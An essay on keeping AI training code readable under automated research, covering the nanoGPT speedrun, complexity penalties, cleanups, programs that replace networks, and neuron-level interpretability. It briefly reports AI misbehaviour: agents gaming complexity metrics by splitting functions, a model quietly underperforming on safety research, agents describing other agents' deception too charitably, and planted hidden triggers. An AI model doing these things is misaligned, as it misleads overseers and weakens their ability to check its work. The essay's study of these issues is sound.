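The nanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors, has the longest public history of changes to training code. Since May 2024, 77 records have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, a factor of 32. The average record saved about 4.4% of the remaining time. People wrote most of the record-setting code, though AI systems contributed to a few of the recent records.

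The NanoGPT speedrun code has accumulated many techniques. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists a dozen that it already contained in July 2025, including the Muon optimizer, skip connections between distant layers, an output layer with low-precision numbers, and attention windows that widen during training. Each has a name and a purpose, so an expert can look it up, but a newcomer has to learn all of them and how they interact before changing anything safely.

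The gains per change have become smaller. Muon cut the time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, with an update rule that takes four lines in OPTScientist's language. One recent AI-assisted change saved about 0.9% by merging two operations on the graphics processor. When a run takes 84 seconds, saving one second is a visible improvement, and in a competition that measures only time, it counts however awkward the code is.

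*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* uses successive record scripts as the starting points for 19 tasks. Anyone could measure the length, erosion and verbosity of every record script to see how far the code has decayed, whether the decay is steady and whether contributors ever reverse it. Finding a simplification that left the training time unchanged would be especially informative, because contributors don't get a record for making one.

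Automated research on the speedrun already involves very many rounds. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks on a version of the competition where they could change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting values and some other settings. They cut the number of training steps by 2%, from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930.

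### Shavit's argument

Some computer scientists think trying to keep machine-written code readable is a mistake. In *Farewell to human readable code* (MIT CSAIL, 2026), MIT professor Nir Shavit argues that AI systems write clear code only because they learned from code written by people. Chess and Go programs also imitated people at first, but once they trained by playing against themselves, they began to make moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects models trained to optimize code to lose human habits of clarity and structure in the same way.

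Programs would then become what Shavit calls "algorithmic objects". People could test their behavior, much as physicists test nature, but looking inside them would take a lot of work and might not reveal much. Trusted AI tools would check that programs were correct, fast and safe, and the AI that wrote a program could always analyze or change it later. Shavit wants universities to teach students how to use code that nobody needs to read.

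One reader, Marc, who wrote assembly code around 1980, replied that this is just another level of abstraction, since hardly anyone programs in assembly now. The comparison works only in part, because a programmer who uses a compiler can still read and edit the source code, and the compiler translates it by fixed rules. When an agent writes the program, the level above the code is a request in English, which leaves many decisions open.

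The chess analogy has a weakness too. Every move affects who wins, but variable names and comments don't affect how fast a program runs. Training for speed alone would not push models to keep or drop them, so much depends on whether readable code helps the agents themselves. SlopCodeBench offers some evidence on this. A program's erosion had almost no correlation with the agent's success at the next checkpoint (−0.02). Its length had a weak negative correlation with success (−0.21) and a stronger positive one with cost (0.50). Training agents on long projects might therefore teach them to write shorter programs, but not necessarily clearer ones.

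Shavit is probably right that optimization alone won't preserve a readable style, but that isn't a reason to give the style up. Developers choose what to reward in training, and the verbosity scores of recent models have fallen. Shavit's alternative would also defeat the purpose of a code-only rule, which is to let people check a system's work without relying on another AI's judgment.

### Putting complexity into the score

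The most direct countermeasure is to penalize complexity during the search, for example by lowering a program's score for every line. A laboratory then has to decide how much performance a line is worth. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) describes a search that avoids this decision. It sorts programs into 48 groups by how complex their code is and how much they compress a text, and keeps the best program in each group. A complicated program can't displace a simple one in another group, so people can compare them at the end and choose. In *LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026), the search instead prompts the language model to increase or decrease a particular feature of the code, such as its length.

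Measuring complexity while the agent works has had the largest effect so far. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four recent models on SlopCodeBench. After every step that changed the code, the agent received a list of any just-edited functions with complexity above 6 and a request to simplify them. A control group received only a general reminder to write maintainable code.

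| Model | Erosion with reminder only | Change with complexity list |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 |

Erosion almost disappeared and stayed low at every checkpoint. The messages made up only about 1% of the text the models processed. The list was hardly necessary for Haiku, because the repeated reminder alone had already lowered its erosion by 0.38.

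An agent can achieve such scores without simplifying the code. In the three-function example above, it could split the first function, which has 11 branch points, into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7. Erosion would fall from 0.79 to zero, but a reader would still have to understand the same 11 branch points. Chapados and colleagues tested for this in both groups by merging every helper function used only once into the function that called it. For DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, only 8 to 18% of the difference in erosion between the groups remained.

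Most of the improvement therefore came from splitting functions, but not all of the splitting was superficial. The total number of branches fell by 14 to 21% for these three models. Chapados and colleagues also read the 20 largest reductions by DeepSeek and GLM, and found that 17 had divided the code into parts with a clear name and purpose. Such parts could well help a reader, though nobody tested this on people.

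The effect on correctness was too small to detect for any single model. When Chapados and colleagues combined complexity lists with reports on untested lines, one analysis of all four models pointed to a small loss in correctness. A laboratory could accept that loss for its training code, but it should measure decay by something other than the score its agents see. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) gives another reason for a separate measure. It finds that complexity and verbosity don't fully explain why agents' code is harder to build on, and the causes are often subtler differences in how the code behaves.

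### Scheduled simplification

A laboratory can also set aside some rounds for cleaning up the code. If quality falls by 1.3 points per round and a cleanup restores ten points, the laboratory needs a cleanup about every eight rounds. Ten is only an example, so the laboratory would have to measure how much its own cleanups restore.

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) describes how an agent can clean up code. The agent first gets the program running and its tests passing, and records the commands for both. It then deletes dead branches and commented-out code, merges duplicates, and breaks up the worst structures. In one case, it moved a group of functions out of a 2,800-line class.

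Cleanups to training code can be checked more strictly than cleanups to most software. If a cleanup only rearranges the code, a run with the same random seed should produce the same loss at every step, apart from rounding error. A few hundred steps are enough to expose most mistakes. If the losses differ by more than rounding error, the agent has changed the algorithm, and the edit needs a full evaluation.

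A second kind of cleanup removes edits that never helped. The laboratory takes out each kept edit in turn and retrains without it. This should catch many of the edits that were kept because of lucky results, though a few runs per edit may not be enough to judge very small effects. Because agents tend to restore deleted lines as they search, they also need a list of what earlier cleanups removed and why.

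### Rewriting from a specification

Rewriting code from scratch removes all the clutter at once. This used to be slow and risky, but agents have become much better at it. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), agents rewrote the live collaboration system of a document editor that kept crashing. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, and two experienced engineers scored 89 and 96. Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 33.5.

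Training code is harder to rewrite because much of its performance may depend on details that nobody wrote down. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 cases in which a search had found a new best program, and for each one gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, but they were almost never identical to the original and typically reached only 76% of its score. A prompt is therefore a poor specification of a program, even when it includes all the context that the first model had.

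A better specification would list every technique in the program, with its purpose and measured gain. An agent would then write the new version from that list without seeing the old code. This is the same procedure used to explain a found program, applied to a whole file. The researchers would leave out anything they can't explain, and the new version's score would show whether it mattered. The speedrun would be a good place to practice, because the tasks in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* already come with descriptions of each improvement, from pseudocode to short papers.

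A rewrite changes every line, so reviewers have to read the whole program again. They can do this every month for a single file like train.py. For a large code base, it would create another backlog, so the laboratory would have to rewrite one component at a time.

### Refusing small gains

In program.md, Karpathy already asks the agent to reject small improvements that make the code ugly. A laboratory can turn this request into a rule by requiring a minimum improvement for each added line. This minimum should depend on the size of typical gains. In nasuy's session, the score improved by 0.0282 bits per byte in total. Halving the batch size accounted for 0.0119 of this, and the other 22 edits averaged 0.0007 each. If the minimum were 0.0002 per added line, an average edit could add three lines. Halving the batch size would pass easily because it adds no lines.

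An agent could avoid a penalty on added lines by squeezing more into each line, so the rule should count symbols instead. It should also give the agent credit for whatever it deletes and set a higher penalty for code that many other parts depend on.

Small gains add up, so refusing them has a real cost. A laboratory that turned down twenty improvements of 1% each would need

1.01²⁰ = 1.22

times as much computing for the same result. If progress halves the computing needed each year, this is a delay of about three and a half months.

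Some of the loss is avoidable, because many small gains come from better numbers, which don't require more code. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of searches on mathematical tasks and tuned the numbers in them, with 24 trials each, without changing their structure. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program matched or beat the search's final result. Before accepting an edit that adds code, a laboratory could therefore tune the existing program and compare the edit with the tuned version.

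## What readable training code leaves unknown about the trained model

Even if a laboratory's training code is still clear after thousands of rounds of automated research, running it produces a file of weights. A reviewer who understands every line of Karpathy's train.py cannot predict what the network it trains will write. This unpredictability is the strongest objection to the code-only rule, because most of the harm that people fear from advanced AI would come from what a trained model does.

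### What a reader can learn from the code

Someone who reads a developer's code carefully can answer questions like these with confidence:

- *How far back can the model look?* The layer definitions give the limit for each layer. In Olmo 3, some layers have no limit, so the model can use the whole input.
- *Can the model carry anything over from one conversation to the next?* If the program that runs it saves no text and leaves the weights alone, it can't.
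- *What did training reward?* Olmo 3's mathematics checker looks only at the final answer, so a right answer reached by false reasoning earned the full reward.

The same reader cannot answer these:

- Will the model get a particular medical question right?
- Will it behave differently if something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested?
- Is there a rare phrase that makes it do something its developers never intended?

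In one sense the code determines the answers to the second group of questions, because together with the data and the random seed it fixes every weight, apart from rounding error. But the only known way to find them is to run the training and study the result. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers know a trained network's arithmetic exactly but not why that arithmetic leads to the behavior they see. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of such models to biology, because nobody deliberately programmed the mechanisms inside them.

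Reward code is useful in a more limited way, because it helps a reviewer decide what to test in the trained model. After reading the mathematics checker, a reviewer might suspect that the model has learned to write careless reasoning before correct answers, but only tests on the model can confirm this.

### Writing the model as code too

One proposal is that the trained model should also be readable code. *Position Paper* (Juliano, 2019) calls this transparent machine learning. A learning system, itself written as source code, would turn data into a program in a common programming language, clear enough for a reasonably skilled engineer to modify. Juliano put clarity ahead of efficiency because "incomprehensible source code is just another type of opaque model".

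The paper describes obstacles and contains no working system. One obstacle is the vast number of possible programs. Another, which Juliano calls the labeling problem, is that the first results would probably be functions with names like `_EB29F654701535CC` and arguments called `_0` to `_8`. Better names would only partly solve this, because a readable program also has to use algorithms and data structures that programmers recognize. Juliano thought good comments might require general AI. Language models now write names and comments easily, but the comment in EoH's bin-packing heuristic shows that such comments can be wrong.

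Juliano also proposed a way to handle readable programs that run too slowly. People would study the readable version, and the system would then produce a faster one, with a proof that both compute the same thing. Proofs in machine learning usually fail because there is no exact specification, but here the readable program would be the specification.

In 2024 Segerie and Gédéon, of the French Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, proposed a more concrete plan, which they call constructability:

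1. Train a strong coding model by ordinary deep learning, and keep it confined to the laboratory because nobody can guarantee that it is safe.
2. Have it write an AI system as plain code, one reviewable change at a time.
3. Check each change with human and automated reviews, test every part separately, and try the whole system in simulations.
4. Deploy only the audited program, never the coding model.

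The result would be many specialized systems, for instance one that washes dishes and one that walks the dog. Where plain code is too hard to write, a small, shallow network could do a narrow job such as recognizing a petal.

The best precedent for relying on readable code is the chess program Stockfish. Between versions 1 and 10, its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. It became far stronger than any human player without using a neural network. However, its developers added a network in 2020 because the network's learned weights evaluated positions better than the rules they had written in code.

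Segerie and Gédéon say their plan depends on whether any modular program can match AlphaZero at the board game Go, or GPT-2 at continuing text, or whether such performance requires a large, densely connected network. They call this question "non-connectionism scalability". They argue that the program might be big but not impossibly so. A person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, that is 100 million lines, about as many as in Apple's desktop operating system.

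The estimate is weakest for skills that people cannot put into words, such as recognizing a face. Someone also has to read the resulting code. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, 100 million lines take 250,000 to 500,000 hours, or about 500 to 1,000 years of work for one reviewer at 40 hours a month. Segerie and Gédéon expect AI systems to do much of this reviewing, which would again require trusting a neural network.

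They also built a small prototype that recognizes a class of flower photographs, mostly daisies. A written outline defines a flower as a head (petals and a disk), leaves and a stem, and a separate tiny network detects each part. The prototype was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing gives 50%, while an ordinary network with about 1,000 weights reached 92%. Replacing the petal detector with another that they had trained separately barely changed the accuracy, which was encouraging. But they had to sort the training images of flower parts by hand because language models were too unreliable at it.

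Segerie and Gédéon raise several objections to their own proposal. Laboratories would have to agree not to deploy their strongest models directly, a situation they call very unstable. A leaked program would be as useful to criminals as to anyone else. The code might also pursue a slightly wrong goal. They assume, as a working hypothesis, that the coding model does not deceive its reviewers in a sophisticated way. That assumption looks riskier now that OpenAI has caught a model quietly doing worse work on safety research. They consider their case for feasibility very reasonable and their case for safety somewhat weaker.

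### How far programs can replace networks

Two recent methods test the feasibility question on small tasks. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) introduced LeaPR, in which a language model writes features and decision trees combine them. A feature is a function that turns an input into one number. One of LeaPR's chess features adds up 1 / (1 + s) over a player's pawns, where s is the number of steps to promotion, and gives extra weight to pawns that no enemy pawn can stop. A decision tree applies a series of tests to such numbers to reach a prediction.

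The more successful version of LeaPR grows a tree and finds the branch that causes the most errors. It then prompts the language model for a feature that separates the examples in that branch. For a branch that mixed up handwritten 5s and 8s, the model generated a feature that counts line ends, because a 5 has loose ends and an 8 has almost none. The finished predictor uses up to 1,000 such features and combines the outputs of 500 trees.

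In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write the whole program. They showed it 100 labeled examples, let it propose up to five programs, and kept the one with the fewest errors on 100 other examples. The table compares both methods with networks on the same tasks.

| Task | Program | Best network-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Rate chess positions (correlation with Stockfish) | 0.81 | 0.80, with 250 times as much data |
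| Choose Stockfish's move | 33.5% | 58.5%, with 2,500 times as much data |
| Handwritten digits | 96.9% | 98.8% |
| Pictures of clothing | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| Tell AI-written from human text (F1 score) | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Predict high income from census data | 75.8% | 77.7% |
| Parity of 10 unknown bits out of 100 | 100% | 51% |
| Is a 100-digit number prime? | 100% | 59% |
| Parity of a SHA-256 hash | 50% | 51% |

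Programs clearly outperform models trained by gradient descent on parity and primes. In the parity task, the label depends on whether an unknown set of ten bits contains an odd number of ones. Knowing any nine of them doesn't help predict the label, so gradient descent gets no signal that it is close. There are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten, but each example is a linear equation in the unknown choice of bits, so ordinary algebra can find the right one. For primes, the language model recognized the pattern and wrote a known primality test. GPT-5 reached 100% on ten of 13 such tasks with a tool for running programs, and on only one without it.

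These tasks favor programs because Singhal and colleagues chose ones with short, exact rules. Even a short rule can't be learned from examples that contain no hint of it. No method did better than chance on SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with a short, public definition, because its outputs look random.

A short program that fits its data also comes with a guarantee. If it has L characters from an alphabet of size |Σ| and correctly labels m random examples, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

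(L ln |Σ| + ln(2L² / δ)) / m.

For a program of 100 characters, an alphabet of 128, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is about 5%. A program of 50,000 lines of 40 characters each would need nearly 200 million examples for the same guarantee. The advantage therefore disappears as programs approach the size of useful AI systems.

Programs fall behind neural networks on images and chess. On digits, LeaPR makes about 2.6 times as many errors as the best network. Decision trees trained only on raw pixels score 95.6% on digits and 88.3% on clothing, so the written features add little. The language model was at a disadvantage because it was given the names of the classes but none of the pictures. In chess, LeaPR chose Stockfish's move slightly more often than a network trained on 50 million positions. With 500 million positions, the network did far better than LeaPR, which gained almost nothing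 from training on more than 200,000. Poesia and Sampaio suggest this is partly because each feature works directly on the input, so later features can't build on earlier ones as a deep network's layers do.

The largest chess predictor is also a hard case for defining "readable". It contains up to 50,000 lines of feature code, which would take a careful reader 125 to 250 hours. Each function has a description, and most are easy to follow. But a prediction combines 500 trees, each up to 50 comparisons deep, so it can depend on 25,000 comparisons. Each comparison uses a fitted threshold, so the draft rule's limit of thirty fitted numbers would exclude the predictor if the limit applied to models.

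Named features still help people find mistakes. Poesia and Sampaio trained a predictor to tell land birds from water birds. It correctly classified every land bird photographed on land but only 84% of those shown against water. For one misclassified bird, they calculated which features had most influenced the answer, and the descriptions of two of the top three mentioned vegetation. The predictor had learned to use the background. Reading the training code could not have revealed this, because the cause was in the photographs.

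### Models of ten rules

A much smaller program is possible if a task allows it. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, describe a system called CLIPPER whose models typically contain between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the setup. In each round, a language model sees up to 100 examples, chosen mainly from those that the existing rules get wrong, and writes one rule as a short Python function. The system tests the rule on all the training data and gives it a weight of about

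½ ln(p / q),

where p and q are the shares of positive and negative examples that it covers, counting difficult examples more. A rule with p = 0.20 and q = 0.05 gets a weight of 0.69. To make a prediction, the program adds the weights of the rules that apply to a fixed starting value and checks whether the sum is positive. A person can do this by hand, and the language model plays no part in it.

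With 750 training texts, CLIPPER's average error on spam and sentiment tasks was 16.4%, compared with 26.0% for an older rule learner that could use the same words. On tables of data, the two had similar error rates. CLIPPER's accuracy comes partly from the language model's general knowledge. When Kumar and colleagues replaced column and category names with meaningless codes, its average error on tables rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. They compared CLIPPER mainly with other rule learners, so these results don't show whether ten rules can match a neural network.

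Small readable classifiers are already useful for checking AI. In METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, which Kumar and colleagues cite, researchers and AI agents together wrote simple text patterns to sort messages. The investigators didn't have these agents sort the messages directly because they had seen them describe other agents' deceptive behavior too charitably.

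None of these tasks comes close to holding a conversation or writing software. Programs can replace networks when a task has an exact rule or a few strong clues are enough. Nobody has shown that either condition holds for the tasks language models do.

### Extracting programs from networks

The reverse approach is to train a network first and then turn it into code. Symbolic distillation does this for update rules by copying their outputs, but a researcher can also look inside the network. Michaud, Liao and colleagues, in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this in a method called MIPS:

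1. Train a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory, and search for the simplest one that solves the task perfectly.
2. Remove redundant parts.
3. Group the memory's values into a small number of states, and list which state follows from each state and input.
4. Find a formula for that list and print it as Python.

A network that reads bits one at a time and outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd may hold several numbers in memory, but their values fall into two groups, one for odd and one for even. An input of 1 switches the group and an input of 0 doesn't. This rule can be written as a one-line program.

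MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks, and GPT-4 solved 30 by writing programs from descriptions of the same tasks. Together they solved 43, including 13 that only MIPS solved and 11 that only GPT-4 solved. MIPS learned nothing from human code, so it could in principle find an algorithm that nobody has written. But it depends on memory values forming neat groups, which they don't do in large language models.

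Language models are transformers, which have no such step-by-step memory. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a transformer designed for extraction, the Discrete Transformer. Its attention can only copy a single number from one position to another, and each small subnetwork combines two numbers. Early in training, each part uses a weighted mixture of possible inputs, which gradually narrows to definite ones. A program then tests whether each attention unit follows a simple pattern, such as always copying the previous number, and fits a formula to each subnetwork.

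The first version of the extracted code is not pretty. For the task of comparing the last two bits, it contains constants like −0.41 and 3.57. Multiplied out and rounded, it becomes

y = x_t + x_{t−1} − 2 x_t x_{t−1},

which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

Zhang and colleagues extracted perfectly accurate programs for 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, about as many as MIPS did. They also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, where MIPS doesn't apply. On a task about motion in a magnetic field, the extracted program was right only 2% of the time. They had excluded tasks whose rules their formulas could not express.

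The design gives up much of what makes transformers powerful. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that combining information from many positions may require more layers as the input gets longer. No developer could train a competitive language model this way today. The method might work for a small component with few inputs, when a laboratory under the code-only rule has searched for a program and failed to find one.

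### Reading the weights

If the model has to remain a network, people can try to read the network, and the obvious place to start is its neurons. A neuron in a language model computes one number a, its activation, and adds a · w to the model's running state, where w is a list of numbers fixed by training. For years most researchers thought that neurons were the wrong unit to study. Anthropic (2023) explained that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the mixtures. Reading was also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand what the tools showed for a prompt of only tens of words.

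This view has changed quickly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that tracing a computation through neurons takes no more units than tracing it through autoencoder features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons are understandable as they are. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In an open model with 32 billion weights, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Some neurons that seemed to mix several ideas had grown from a single one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages come from preliminary checks and depend on what counts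 as one job.

A follow-up with firmer measurements, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised another model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, which a second model could use to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. However, random text is an easy comparison, and some neurons had several unrelated roles.

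Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reached similar conclusions by looking at what neurons add to the output. It found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel, so it has the same effect in contexts that look unrelated.

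Training code cannot show whether a model has a hidden trigger, but examining the model's neurons may help. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that researchers had planted. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose.

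A labeled neuron, like a well-named variable, helps a reader follow a computation but doesn't explain the whole algorithm, which gets bigger as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Descriptions of neurons could also fail in unfamiliar situations, where dangerous behavior is most likely to surprise people. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether interpretability techniques work on the laboratories' unpublished architectures.

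### Where effort would do more good

The case for shifting effort from the code-only rule to interpretability research on the weights is that the weights determine the model's behavior. This research also doesn't require developers to give up performance, and it is becoming more urgent because models reveal less in what they write. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. By comparison, a rule that keeps optimizers readable mostly preserves readability that developers already have.

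Interpretability doesn't give a complete answer either. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to decompose whole networks and toward uses that could help within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehavior that a model doesn't put into words and finding what causes it. Reading code can give near-certain answers to the questions it can settle, such as whether an optimizer opens a file. A neuron description that is right 95% of the time could still miss a hidden trigger, because the trigger would be a rare exception.

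Keeping training code readable and interpreting the trained model also depend on each other. Tools for interpreting neurons rely on an architecture in which each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, and an automated researcher might replace it with one that scores slightly better and breaks the tools. Under a code-only rule, people could at least see the change. Changes to the architecture can also make neurons easier to understand. Cammarata found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer of an old image model, but after ordinary improvements to its design, with the same size and data, 99 to 100% were easy to understand. A laboratory could therefore rerun its interpretability tools after every change to the architecture and reject changes that make the neurons harder to describe. If the laboratory also allowed learned optimizers and reward models, its researchers would have several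 networks to interpret for every model they train.

Keeping already readable code readable takes little time away from interpretability research. Fully explaining a component takes more, because it requires experts who could otherwise be doing that research. Two specialists would probably learn more about a model's behavior by studying the model for a week than by spending that week explaining its optimizer. Reward and data code is an exception, because a flaw there can directly shape what the model learns, and a reviewer who finds one can tell interpretability researchers what to look for.
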